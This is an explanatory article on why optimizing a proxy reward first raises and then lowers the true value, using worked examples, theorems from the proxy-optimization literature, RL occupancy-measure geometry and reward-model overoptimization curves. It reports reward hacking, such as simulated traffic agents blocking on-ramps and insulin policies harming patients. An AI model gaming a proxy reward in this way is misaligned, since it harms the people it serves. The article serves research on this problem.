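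The first step of training is a poor guide to where training ends. In the same experiment, Nadaf examined three models that other researchers had trained until they gave harmful answers on many subjects. The cosine between their total change during training and the original gradient was only 0.003 to 0.004, less than for a single step on harmless chat. A gradient describes the effect of small changes near the starting point, and these models had moved well away from it.

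The side effect also depends on the optimizer. Many training methods rescale the gradient, so some settings move further than they would under the plain formula. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies how further training can revive privacy risks in language models, points out that rescaling can reverse the sign of the side effect. For example, if the nail factory has the same slack but changes both settings by 0.1, instead of changing maintenance three times as much as speed, it still makes more nails, but strength falls by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.02.

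### When do both rise together?

The phrase "both rise together" usually refers to the proxy and the true value. Both rise as long as the gains in the proxy attributes outweigh any losses in the omitted ones. The efficient robot raises both while it has slack, without improving any omitted attribute.

An omitted attribute rises along with the proxy only if the optimizer's actual step, after any rescaling, points less than 90° away from that attribute's gradient and is small enough for the formula to hold. In practice, some problem, such as poor maintenance or an oversized mold, must be holding back both the proxy and the attribute, and the optimizer must reduce that problem more than it creates new ones. The improvement lasts only as long as this remains true. For every omitted attribute to rise, the step must meet these conditions for all of them at once, which is possible only if the system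 has slack across the whole list.

A more capable optimizer may satisfy these conditions less often. A factory with only one mold setting cannot change the number of nails without also changing their size. If its engineers learn to adjust length and thickness separately, they can make more nails without changing their size, or by reducing their strength instead. An omitted attribute that used to improve along with the proxy may stop improving, or start to fall, while the factory still has slack.

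## Does the true value peak when the frontier is reached?

The true value can peak when the system reaches the frontier, some time later, or only when the proxy reaches its maximum. The timing depends mainly on how much the system has of the omitted attributes when it reaches the frontier. If it has more of them than people would choose given what they could get in exchange, cutting them back raises the true value for a while, but if it has less, every cut lowers it.

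### Four starting points for one recommender

The post recommender example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can illustrate all three outcomes. Its attributes are ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). As before, the true value is their sum, their squares sum to at most 100, and the designers reward A + B. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

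Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that A and B both start at 1. The floor and starting values are not from the paper. The robot is efficient in the sense of the previous section, so it leaves C and D unchanged while there is slack. It raises A and B equally, because that raises their sum with the fewest resources. Once it reaches the frontier, it cuts C and D equally so that A and B can keep rising. The table gives the true value at each stage.

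| C and D at the start | Start | Frontier reached | Peak | Proxy at its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 each | 16 | 16 | 20 | 14.14 |
| 6.5 each | 15 | 18.57 | 20 | 14.14 |
| 2 each | 6 | 17.56 | 17.56 | 14.14 |
| 0 each | 2 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

When C and D start at 6.5, their squares add up to 84.5, which leaves 15.5 for the squares of A and B. The robot therefore reaches the frontier when A and B are each about 2.78, at a true value of 18.57. From there, A² + C² must equal 50, and the true value is 2(A + C), which peaks at 20 when A and C are both 5. The robot continues past that point until A and B are about 7.07 and C and D are zero.

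When C and D start at 2, the robot reaches the frontier with A and B at 6.78. That is already more than 5, so the true value falls from then on. When C and D start at 0, the robot has nothing to cut, so it reaches the frontier and the proxy's maximum at the same time, and the true value never falls. When C and D start at 7, the robot starts on the frontier, but the true value still rises from 16 to 20 before it falls.

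If C and D start anywhere between 0 and 5, the true value peaks when the robot reaches the frontier. If they start above 5, it peaks later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system begins with a chronological or random ranking of posts, which gives users plenty of diversity and well-being. That resembles the first two rows more than the last two. In their version, the true value also plateaus before it drops, which fits a peak somewhere along the frontier better than a sudden reversal when the system reaches it.

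The true value falls fastest, relative to the proxy's rise, near the proxy's maximum. Between the peak and the point where A and B are 7 and C and D are 1, the proxy rises from 10 to 14 and the true value falls from 20 to 16. Over the proxy's last 0.14, the true value falls another 1.86. An optimizer that stops slightly short of the maximum can avoid a good part of the loss.

### When a trade on the frontier helps

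Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a quantity that explains these turning points. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the true value gained by spending one more unit of the shared resource on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The first term is how fast the true value U rises with the attribute, and the second is how fast the attribute uses up the resource. (The C in this formula is the constraint function, not content diversity.) In the recommender, raising an attribute slightly adds the same amount to the true value whatever its level, but uses an amount of the resource proportional to that level. The sensitivity is therefore 1/(2sᵢ), which is 1/2 at level 1 and 1/14 at level 7.

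On the frontier, the robot can spend a small amount r of the resource on a proxy attribute j only by taking it from something else. If it takes it from an omitted attribute k, then

change in true value ≈ r × (sensitivity of j − sensitivity of k).

So a gain in the proxy raises the true value as long as the proxy attribute has the higher sensitivity, and lowers it afterwards. The true value peaks when the two sensitivities are equal.

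Suppose ad revenue is 1 and diversity is 7. Moving one unit of the resource from diversity to ad revenue raises ad revenue by 0.41 and lowers diversity by 0.07. When ad revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, the same move raises ad revenue by 0.07 and lowers diversity by 1, to zero.

The rule also gives the right answer for the kitchen, where the sensitivity of the number of meals is Q/(4 + Q²) and that of quality is 1/(2Q), both per minute of cooking time. At quality 4 these are 0.2 and 0.125, so the cooks should make more meals and take less care over each. At quality 2 both are 0.25, which is why the true value peaked at 60 meals. At quality 1 they are 0.2 and 0.5, so the diners would be better off with fewer meals.

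It also shows how far wrong the disc example from *Constructing Goodhart* was. The sum x + y starts to fall at the edge only if x is at least as large as y on arrival. An optimizer that starts at x = 0, y = 0.6 reaches the boundary at x = 0.8, and the sum immediately falls from 1.4. One that starts at x = 0, y = 0.8 arrives with the same sum but can still raise it to 1.41, a trivial gain. But an optimizer that starts on the boundary, at x = 0, y = 1, raises the sum from 1 to 1.41 with no slack, then brings it back down to 1.

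The sensitivities may never cross. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, people value x + 2y, the feasible states satisfy x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. A unit of the resource is always worth 2 when spent on y and 1 when spent on x. If the optimizer starts on the frontier at x = 4, y = 1, the true value rises steadily from 6 to 10 as the optimizer reduces x to 0. The true value can peak before that point only if the sensitivities change along the way, either because people care less about each extra unit of an attribute or because each extra unit takes more of the resource.

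The true value can also change direction more than once. The table assumes that the robot cuts diversity and well-being together. Suppose both start at 7 and the robot instead eliminates well-being before it touches diversity, which is just as efficient by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's definition. The true value then rises to 19.37 and falls to 17.10 as well-being runs out. Diversity is still at 7, while ad revenue and engagement quality are each at 5.05, so cutting diversity helps at first. The true value recovers slightly to 17.32, which an observer might mistake for the end of the decline, and then falls to 14.14.

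### A rise does not prove that there was slack

The robots in the first two rows of the table are hard to tell apart from the outside. One starts with no slack and the other with some, but both raise the true value to 20 by the time the proxy reaches 10. They pass through exactly the same states once the proxy reaches 5.57.

Before the true value peaks, reaching the frontier makes only a small difference to how fast it rises. While a robot has slack, each unit it adds to the proxy adds one unit to the true value, because the omitted attributes stay where they are. On the frontier, each further unit of the proxy adds 1 − A/C. With ad revenue (A) at 1 and diversity (C) at 7, that is 0.86. An observer would need accurate measurements of the true value to notice the 14% reduction, and designers who had those measurements would have little need for a proxy.

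In the first row, diversity and well-being fall from the first day, going from 7 to 5 by the time overall value to users peaks. Until then, the company would see ad revenue, engagement and overall value all rise, and might reasonably conclude that the new ranking had made nothing worse. Co-movement is therefore weak evidence of slack. It shows only that the gains have outweighed the losses so far, which can happen because there are no losses or because the losses still reduce overall value only a little.

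The point where slack runs out may not be visible in the true value either. When C and D start at 6.5, the true value gained per unit of proxy drops from 1 to 0.57 at the frontier, which would look like ordinary diminishing returns. When they start at 2, it drops from a gain of 1 to a loss of 2.39. The change is obvious in the second case because the system has so little of the omitted attributes left that cutting them further loses more true value than the rise in the proxy adds.

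A careless robot can also lower the true value while it is still inside the frontier, so we can't tell whether it has reached the frontier from only the rise or only the fall of the familiar curve.

### Slack does not change the end point

Every row of the table ends at 14.14, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 explains. If a robot maximizes the proxy and settles in a final state, every omitted attribute in that state is at its lowest possible level.

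To prove this, suppose that the robot has settled in a state where diversity is still above its floor. Lowering diversity a little would free some of the resource, which the robot could spend on ad revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not reached the maximum. The argument requires only that the constraint is continuous and tightens as any attribute rises, and that the proxy rises with each attribute it includes. It doesn't depend on the starting point. If the proxy has several equally good maxima, different starts could lead to different final states, but the omitted attributes would be at their floors in all of them.

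Theorem 1 does not imply that this outcome is bad. In the last row of the table, the omitted attributes started at their floors, and the robot only increased the true value. In Neth's linear example, people got exactly what they wanted even though the omitted attribute ended at zero.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which a robot that pushes the proxy to its limit will eventually bring the true value down to any chosen level or below, however low, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, and for every route the robot might take. If the condition fails, then for some proxy there is a route that avoids this outcome.

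The condition concerns the states that the constraint permits and that have at least some given true value. For every such value, these states must form a *compact* set, which roughly means that you can't go on forever in any direction without leaving it. Push the world far enough one way or another, and it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that three properties together are enough to ensure this:

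- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually approaches zero;
- each attribute adds to the true value, and uses up the resource, independently of the others;
- an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed minimum.

The first of these matters most. As the robot puts more resources into ad revenue, each further unit adds almost nothing that people care about, while the attributes it is cutting stay as valuable as before or become more so. The Alignment Newsletter summary concludes that, with low enough floors, people would have been better off not using the AI system.

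Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an example of Theorem 2, but the example can't show an unlimited loss, even without the invented floor of zero. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some of the resource. With a sum of squares, this is true only above zero, because an attribute at −1 uses as much as one at 1. The robot would gain nothing by pushing diversity below zero, so the true value would still end at 14.14.

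Another of Neth's examples works better. People value x + y, the proxy is x, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If y cannot fall below 0, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and the true value is also 4.25. If y could fall to −10, the robot would end with x at 4.32 and a true value of −5.68. It would give up ten units of y to gain 0.07 of x. If y had no lower limit, the loss would be unbounded, but x would stay below about 4.32.

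### Worse than the start, or just worse than the peak?

Neth objects that Theorem 2 is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. In the example with the floor at 0, if the optimizer starts at x = 2, y = 2, the true value rises from 4 to 6 at the frontier, where the slack runs out, and then falls to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off than they began. If the optimizer starts at x = 3, y = 3, the true value rises from 6 to 6.58 at the frontier and then falls to the same 4.25, so people end up worse off.

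The theorem's condition is too strong because it excludes any true value that has a lower limit. If the true value can't fall below zero, for example, then the set of states with a true value of at least zero includes every state, even those in which some attribute is arbitrarily low, so the set is not compact. Yet over-optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm even when the true value has a lower limit.

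Neth proposes two simpler conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true value has some omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the robot then can't end in any of those states. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. The robot then ends in a worse state than the one it started in.

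The recommender meets the first condition, since its best state has all four attributes at 5. It doesn't meet the second, even when C and D start at 7, because that start has a true value of 16, and a state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else reaches 17.32. But the robot still ends below 16, because it gives up well-being too. So Actual Balance guarantees a loss but isn't necessary for one.

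Neth also separates two ways of measuring the loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best feasible value minus the final value, which in the recommender is always 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting value minus the final value. If A and B start at 1, this loss is 1.86 when C and D start at 7, and 0.86 when they start at 6.5. When C and D start at 2, it is −8.14, so people gain 8.14 even though the robot over-optimizes. The robot does more good than harm whenever C and D start below about 6.07.

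Slack therefore greatly affects whether people regret using the optimizer, though it doesn't change the final state. It can also prolong the period in which the proxy is useful. In the first two rows of the table, the true value rises during 66% of the proxy's total increase, compared with 95% when C and D start at 2. The slack in the second row didn't prolong this period, because the robot still had to pass the same peak on the frontier as the robot in the first row.

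None of these results establishes how quickly an optimizer reaches the final state, or whether it reaches it at all. They apply to a robot that never stops and a proxy that never changes. A designer could avoid the final state by stopping the recommender when the proxy reached 10, or by replacing the proxy as the sensitivities changed.

### Proxies that count every attribute

Theorems 1 and 2 cover only proxies that leave attributes out entirely, which Neth calls *subset proxies*. In Neth's example of the other kind, people value two attributes but nobody knows how much weight each deserves, so the designers just add them up and may get the trade-offs wrong.

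Cross and colleagues took up this objection by studying *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute that people value but may trade those attributes off at the wrong rates. Their main result is that if the feasible set is bounded, then for any state on the frontier, however little people like it, some tradeoff proxy has its maximum at that state alone. A sufficiently powerful optimizer given that proxy would reach that state, whatever its true value.

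No feasible state is a Pareto improvement on a frontier state, so we can draw a surface through the frontier state that touches the feasible set nowhere else. We can then define a proxy that scores every state on the surface equally and every state beneath it lower, which gives the frontier state the highest score of any feasible state. This construction always works, but it can produce an odd proxy.

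One example is a restaurant agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals. It has accurate data on the number of meals and on customer satisfaction, and its proxy rises with both. Even so, the outcome that scores highest on the proxy could be the one with the most meals and no customer satisfaction.

The proxy need not be odd for this to happen. Suppose the owner of the kitchen with 480 minutes notices that paying by the meal is a mistake and starts paying for the number of meals plus their quality, n + Q. The kitchen can make 120 meals of quality 0, for a score of 120. If it makes 119 meals instead, it has time to raise their quality to only 0.18, for a score of 119.18. No whole number of meals scores higher than 120. The new proxy includes quality but gives it far too little weight, so it leads to the same 120 inedible meals as the old one.

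In the recommender, the outcome depends heavily on the weights. When the proxy is a weighted sum, the robot ends with the four attributes in proportion to their weights.

| Proxy | True value at the end |
|---|---|
| A + B | 14.14 |
| A + B + 0.1 × (C + D) | 15.48 |
| A + B + 0.5 × (C + D) | 18.97 |
| A + B + C + D | 20 |
| 100 × A + B + C + D | 10.30 |

Giving an attribute roughly the right weight matters more than just including it. Even a small weight on diversity and well-being recovers some of the loss, and half the correct weight recovers most of it. But the last proxy in the table, which counts all four attributes, does worse than the first, which omits two of them.

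With the second and third proxies, the true value can still rise and then fall. If C and D start at 7 and the robot cuts them together, it passes the peak of 20 as before, but doesn't go as far beyond it. So a frontier can produce a turning point even when the proxy includes every attribute, as long as the proxy undervalues some attributes relative to others.

The kitchen and the recommender fare so differently because their feasible sets have different shapes. Near its maximum number of meals, the kitchen has to give up very little quality to make one more. The recommender's feasible set is round, so it has to give up a lot elsewhere to gain the last units of ad revenue. Cross and colleagues also stress that their results depend on the shape of the feasible set. A tradeoff proxy leads to the worst of all feasible states, not just the worst on the frontier, only if the set has an unusual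 shape, such as a rhombus with a corner that is neither better nor worse than any other state on all attributes at once. That result assumes that more of any attribute always helps, which is not true in the kitchen, where an extra meal of quality 0 adds nothing.

They also acknowledge that they have shown only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how often training produces each possible proxy. Assuming that training favors simple proxies isn't enough, because the estimate would then depend on how one measures simplicity.

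Marklund and colleagues approach the likelihood of a bad end point differently, by treating the proxy as random. For the proxy to carry a given amount of information about the true value, the designers must send a message at least that long, for instance a data set of people's choices. The paper's model has no attributes and no shared resource, so the reason it gives to expect a bad end point doesn't depend on where the frontier is or how much slack the system had.

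## Why does the true reward rise and then fall in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, to collect as much reward as it can. Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall of the true reward geometrically, treating every way the agent could behave as a point in a solid with flat faces. Training on a proxy moves the agent in a straight line until it hits a face, and then along that face. If the proxy is reasonably good, the true reward rises until the agent hits the face, but it can fall once the path bends. This is close to the explanation based on slack, except that a face of the solid isn't always part of the frontier.

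### Behavior as a point in space

Suppose a warehouse robot decides every minute whether to move parcels, inspect them for damage or stand idle. Its policy gives the probability of each action. If the robot spends a share x of its time moving parcels and a share y inspecting them, the point (x, y) represents its behavior. The shares cannot be negative or add up to more than 1, so the possible points form a triangle. Its three corners represent the policies under which the robot takes the same action every minute.

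Most agents also encounter different situations, called *states*, such as being in one aisle or another. Their behavior is then a longer list, the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the agent takes each action a in each state s:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so dividing the list by 10 gives shares of time like the robot's.

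An agent can't choose these frequencies independently, because it can be in an aisle only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. This gives one equation for each state:

frequency of state s = chance of starting in s + γ × frequency of moves into s.

These equations, and the rule that no frequency is negative, confine the occupancy measures to a *convex polytope*, the many-dimensional version of the triangle. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. On each face, some frequency is zero, so the agent never takes a particular action in a particular state. On one edge of the robot's triangle, the robot never moves parcels. On another it never inspects them, and on the third it never idles.

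The agent's expected reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's frequency times its reward. Expected reward is therefore linear on the polytope, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. If the agent moves in straight segments, the true reward can switch from rising to falling only where the path bends.

### Why both rewards rise at first

Suppose the designers give the robot 2 points for moving parcels and 1 for inspecting them, but people value inspection twice as much as moving. If x and y are the fractions of its time the robot spends moving and inspecting, the proxy reward is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y. The robot starts at (0.1, 0.1), so it idles 80% of the time, and both rewards are 0.3.

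Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow *steepest ascent*, the direction that raises the proxy fastest for the distance traveled. Away from the edges, this direction is (2, 1). A step of (2, 1) raises the proxy by 5 and the true reward by (2, 1) · (1, 2) = 4. As with the nail factory's gradients, both rise if the angle θ between the two rewards is under 90°, and here it is about 37°.

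In the factory example, this held only for small steps. Here both rewards are linear, so the angle between them is the same everywhere and the true reward rises until the first face is reached.

Before measuring the angle, Karwowski and colleagues *project* the rewards onto the space that the polytope occupies, which removes differences between the rewards that a change of policy can't affect. Giving the robot an extra 5 points every minute, whatever it did, would change the list of rewards but not which policy was best. After projection, an angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

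The 90° guarantee applies only to the steepest route. The robot could instead switch all its inspection time to moving parcels, which would take it to (0.2, 0). The proxy would rise to 0.4 and the true reward would fall to 0.2, even though the robot would still be idle 80% of the time. This possibility is hard to avoid. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that if policies can vary freely in every direction, neither reward is constant, and the two rewards rank policies differently, then some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

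### What happens at a face

Along the steepest route, the robot runs out of idle time at about (0.63, 0.37), where the true reward has risen from 0.3 to 1.37. The robot can't continue in the direction (2, 1), because its shares of time would add up to more than 1.

The robot can still follow the part of (2, 1) that runs along the edge. The direction pointing straight out of the edge, called its *normal*, is (1, 1). We can split (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5), which points straight out, and (0.5, −0.5), which runs along the edge. The edge blocks the first part, so the robot follows the second, moving more parcels and inspecting fewer. Each minute it switches from inspecting to moving adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 1 from the true reward. It ends at (1, 0), with a proxy of 2 and a true reward of 1.0.

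Taking the dot product of the true reward with the unblocked part of the proxy gives the general condition. The true reward falls along a face when

cos θ < cos α × cos β,

where α is the angle between the proxy and the normal, and β is the angle between the true reward and the normal. In this example α and β are both about 18°, so the right side is 0.9, while cos θ is 0.8.

Karwowski and colleagues state a simpler condition, that θ must be larger than α. This is necessary for the true reward to fall but not sufficient, because it also matters which side of the proxy the true reward is on. If people cared only about moving parcels, the true reward would be x, which is 27° from the proxy and so further from it than the normal is. But x and the normal are on opposite sides of the proxy, so the bend in the path increases the true reward, which would rise from 0.1 to 0.63 at the edge and 1 at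 the end. In two dimensions, the true reward falls only if the normal lies between the two rewards.

### A boundary is not always the frontier

The edge where the robot never idles is the frontier for moving and inspecting, because more of one requires less of the other. Other boundaries don't force this trade-off. Suppose the robot's scanner overheats if it runs more than 30% of the time, so y can't exceed 0.3.

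| Event | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Scanner limit reached | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| No idle time left | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

The path bends at the scanner limit, but the robot is still idle 20% of the time. It can move more parcels without inspecting fewer, so it hasn't reached the frontier. Both rewards keep rising, although each additional point of proxy reward now comes with 0.5 points of true reward instead of 0.8. The true reward starts to fall only at the second bend, when the robot has no idle time left.

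The proxy also rises more slowly after each bend. It gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first, 2 along the scanner limit and 0.71 along the last edge. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rate never increases under steepest ascent. The path therefore turns further and further from the direction of the proxy, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimization continues.

An agent with many states can hit many boundaries before it reaches the frontier. On a 10-by-10 grid with five actions in each cell, an agent that settles on one action per cell gives up about 400 others. Some of those actions, such as walking into the outer wall, were already useless.

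Conversely, a policy in the middle of the polytope can already be on the frontier. Suppose people working near the robot also value its idle time, because a parked robot can't run into them. Moving, inspecting and idling are now all attributes, and since their shares always add up to 1, every point in the triangle is on the frontier. The true reward still rises at first if a minute of idling is worth less than 4/3, when a minute of moving is worth 1 and a minute of inspecting is worth 2.

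The true reward can even fall before the robot reaches the frontier. Suppose the robot squeaks, and a different route through the warehouse would make it quieter without making anything else worse. The proxy doesn't count noise, so once the robot has no idle time left, the optimizer cuts inspection rather than changing the route. The true reward can therefore fall as soon as the optimizer runs out of slack it can use to raise the proxy, even if other slack remains.

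### How often the true reward fell

To see how common this was, Karwowski and colleagues simulated many small environments. Some were grids, including ones where the agent could slip off a cliff, and others were trees or had random transitions between states. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies increasingly far from it. They then computed the agent's policy at 27 levels of optimization, from a nearly random policy to one nearly optimal for the proxy.

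The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points. This figure, published in 2024, comes from environments small enough to solve almost exactly, without neural networks. It also depends on how the researchers chose the proxies. Some of the blends were very close to the true reward, and none was a reward that a designer had written for a real task, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice.

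The experiment extends the explanation to proxies that contain errors instead of omitting attributes. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and a random one. In reinforcement learning, the agent's limited number of steps can be a shared resource. An agent that spends more steps on actions the proxy wrongly favors has fewer left for actions that people value.

The results broadly fit the geometry. In a further set of simulations, proxies at a larger angle from the true reward tended to produce larger drops (correlation 0.29) and earlier peaks (correlation −0.34). The angle alone accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. This is consistent with the explanation, in which the drop also depends on which faces the path meets, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The number of states made no detectable difference. Most of the drops were small, and a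 stopping rule based on the angle prevented all of them, though it has a drawback that a later section covers.

The most direct evidence about the faces comes from two tiny examples in which the researchers plotted the path. The first had two states and two actions, so its polytope was two-dimensional. Training on the more distant of two proxies raised the true reward until the path reached an edge and turned toward a different corner. The second had three states and two actions, and its path changed direction several times as it met new faces.

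All these runs began near a random policy, which takes every action some of the time and so lies in the interior of the polytope. This corresponds to the nail factory with a random mold. If an agent starts on a face instead, the true reward is not guaranteed to rise at first. For example, if the warehouse robot began with no idle time, training on the same proxy would lower the true reward immediately.

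### The route depends on the optimizer

The steepest direction depends on how we measure distance. For the robot's route above, we used only x and y. Karwowski and colleagues' method would also count changes in idle time. The steepest direction would then turn idle time into time spent moving parcels, without changing the time spent on inspection. The angle between the rewards would be 60° instead of 37°, and the true reward would peak at 1.1 instead of 1.37.

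Another common approach is the *natural policy gradient*, which is closely related to the widely used training algorithms PPO and TRPO. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) studies a version that measures changes relative to the current frequencies, so the same change counts as a larger step for a rare action than for a common one. The paper shows that if this method can adjust the frequencies freely, its path never reaches a face in finite time, so the agent makes some actions very rare but never gives them up completely.

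For the warehouse robot, the path has a simple formula. At time t, the shares of moving, inspecting and idling are in the ratio

0.1e²ᵗ : 0.1eᵗ : 0.8.

The robot's idle time shrinks relative to both its moving time and its inspecting time, but its inspecting time also shrinks relative to its moving time. The share of time it spends inspecting rises from 10% to 15%, then starts to fall when the robot is still idle 42% of the time.

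| How the optimizer measures distance | True reward at its peak | Idle time at the peak | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using x and y | 1.37 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Using all three shares | 1.10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Relative to the current shares | 1.03 | 2.6% | 1.0 |

All three routes start at 0.3 and end at 1.0, but they differ in how much the true reward rises in between. With the natural gradient, the true reward begins to fall while the robot still has some idle time. So an angle under 90° doesn't guarantee that the proxy and the true reward move together throughout the interior for every optimizer. The policies in Karwowski and colleagues' main experiments also kept every action's probability above zero, so they too could approach a face but never reach it.

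With the natural gradient in this example, the true reward rises while the two rewards are positively correlated across the robot's current actions, and it peaks when the correlation reaches zero. At the start the correlation is 0.76, because most minutes are idle and score zero on both rewards. Once there is no idle time, the correlation is −1, because every minute spent moving scores high on the proxy and low on the true reward, and every minute spent inspecting does the opposite.

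*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives a similar rule for a different training method, in which a policy imitates its own successful attempts. When a proxy determines which attempts count as successful, the improvement in true reward at a given state is proportional to the correlation, under the current policy, between actions' advantages on the proxy and on the true reward. An action's advantage is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average at that state.

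### Does the explanation carry over to neural networks?

Training a large agent adjusts the parameters of a neural network, not the frequencies themselves. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms such as PPO and TRPO still make small, local improvements in the space of occupancy measures, which gives some reason to expect the geometry to carry over. But they also note that the relationship between a network's parameters and its occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so training may have no easy way to follow the steepest route.

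Suppose the easiest adjustment to the warehouse robot's network raises the share of time the robot spends moving parcels by 0.01 and lowers the share it spends inspecting by 0.006. The proxy rises by 0.014 and the true reward falls by 0.002, even if the robot is idle most of the day. The angle between the rewards is still under 90°, but the adjustment isn't in the direction the guarantee requires.

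Small changes in a network's actions can also produce large changes in the occupancy measure. If a robot has a 1% chance of leaving the building at each step and can't get back in, it will spend about half its time outside when γ is 0.99. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example from a simulator in which an agent controls insulin doses for people with diabetes. The proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the original left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A seemingly minor change in behavior may therefore move an agent across much of the polytope.

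The geometric argument also holds only if the true reward adds up step by step. Some goals, such as having a robot divide its time evenly between aisles, don't work this way. Milosevic and Scherf approximate such goals linearly around the current policy. The angle between the proxy and the goal then changes as the policy changes, so the true value can peak in the interior, far from any face.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained neural networks on proxies in five environments. They compared the results with a *base policy*, a reasonable starting behavior such as a model of ordinary human driving. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

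| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy left people worse off than they were under the base policy in every environment. The warehouse robot, by contrast, finished with a much higher true reward than it started with. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* only for policies that end up with a lower true reward than the base policy.

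Their results show that networks can do a lot of harm by optimizing a proxy, but not that the networks first ran out of ways to improve both the proxy and the true reward. They compare only the start and end of training, so they don't show whether the true reward rose in between. In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drove among human drivers, and the proxy was average speed. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely. This saved time for one group at the expense of another, and the network might have learned to do it while there were still ways to speed up traffic for everyone.

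For the same reason, the distance an agent has moved through the polytope doesn't show whether it has begun to do harm. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three neural-network policies in small gridworlds: a safe starting policy, one then trained on a flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. The paper scores each policy by its flawed reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting behavior. In many cases, no penalty size ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both others, because any penalty large enough to rule out the harmful policy also ruled out the good one.

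## Does slack explain the curves seen in language models?

Language models provide the best-known examples of a true reward that rises and then falls, but slack probably isn't the main explanation. The true reward peaks at a higher level when the reward model is trained on more preference data, even if the language model and its resources stay the same. Slack better explains a few recent experiments in which researchers tracked a particular attribute, such as answer length, as well as the reward.

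### The original curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can optimize a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Having people judge all the answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the *gold* model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels.

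Gao and colleagues optimized the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to the same question, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that it tends to give high-scoring answers.

They measured the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence*, which is larger the more the model's behavior has changed:

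KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The sum runs over all possible answers x. Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives x, and P(x) is the probability after optimization. Suppose a model gives a short answer half the time and a long one the other half. If training makes it give the long answer 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. The unit is called a *nat*.

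The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 nats for 64 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. OpenAI reports in a post on the mathematics of this method that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

In the gold-model experiments, the gold reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. If d is that square root, these formulas fit the curves well:

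- best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial rise, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at 1.25 at 6.25 nats and falls back to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

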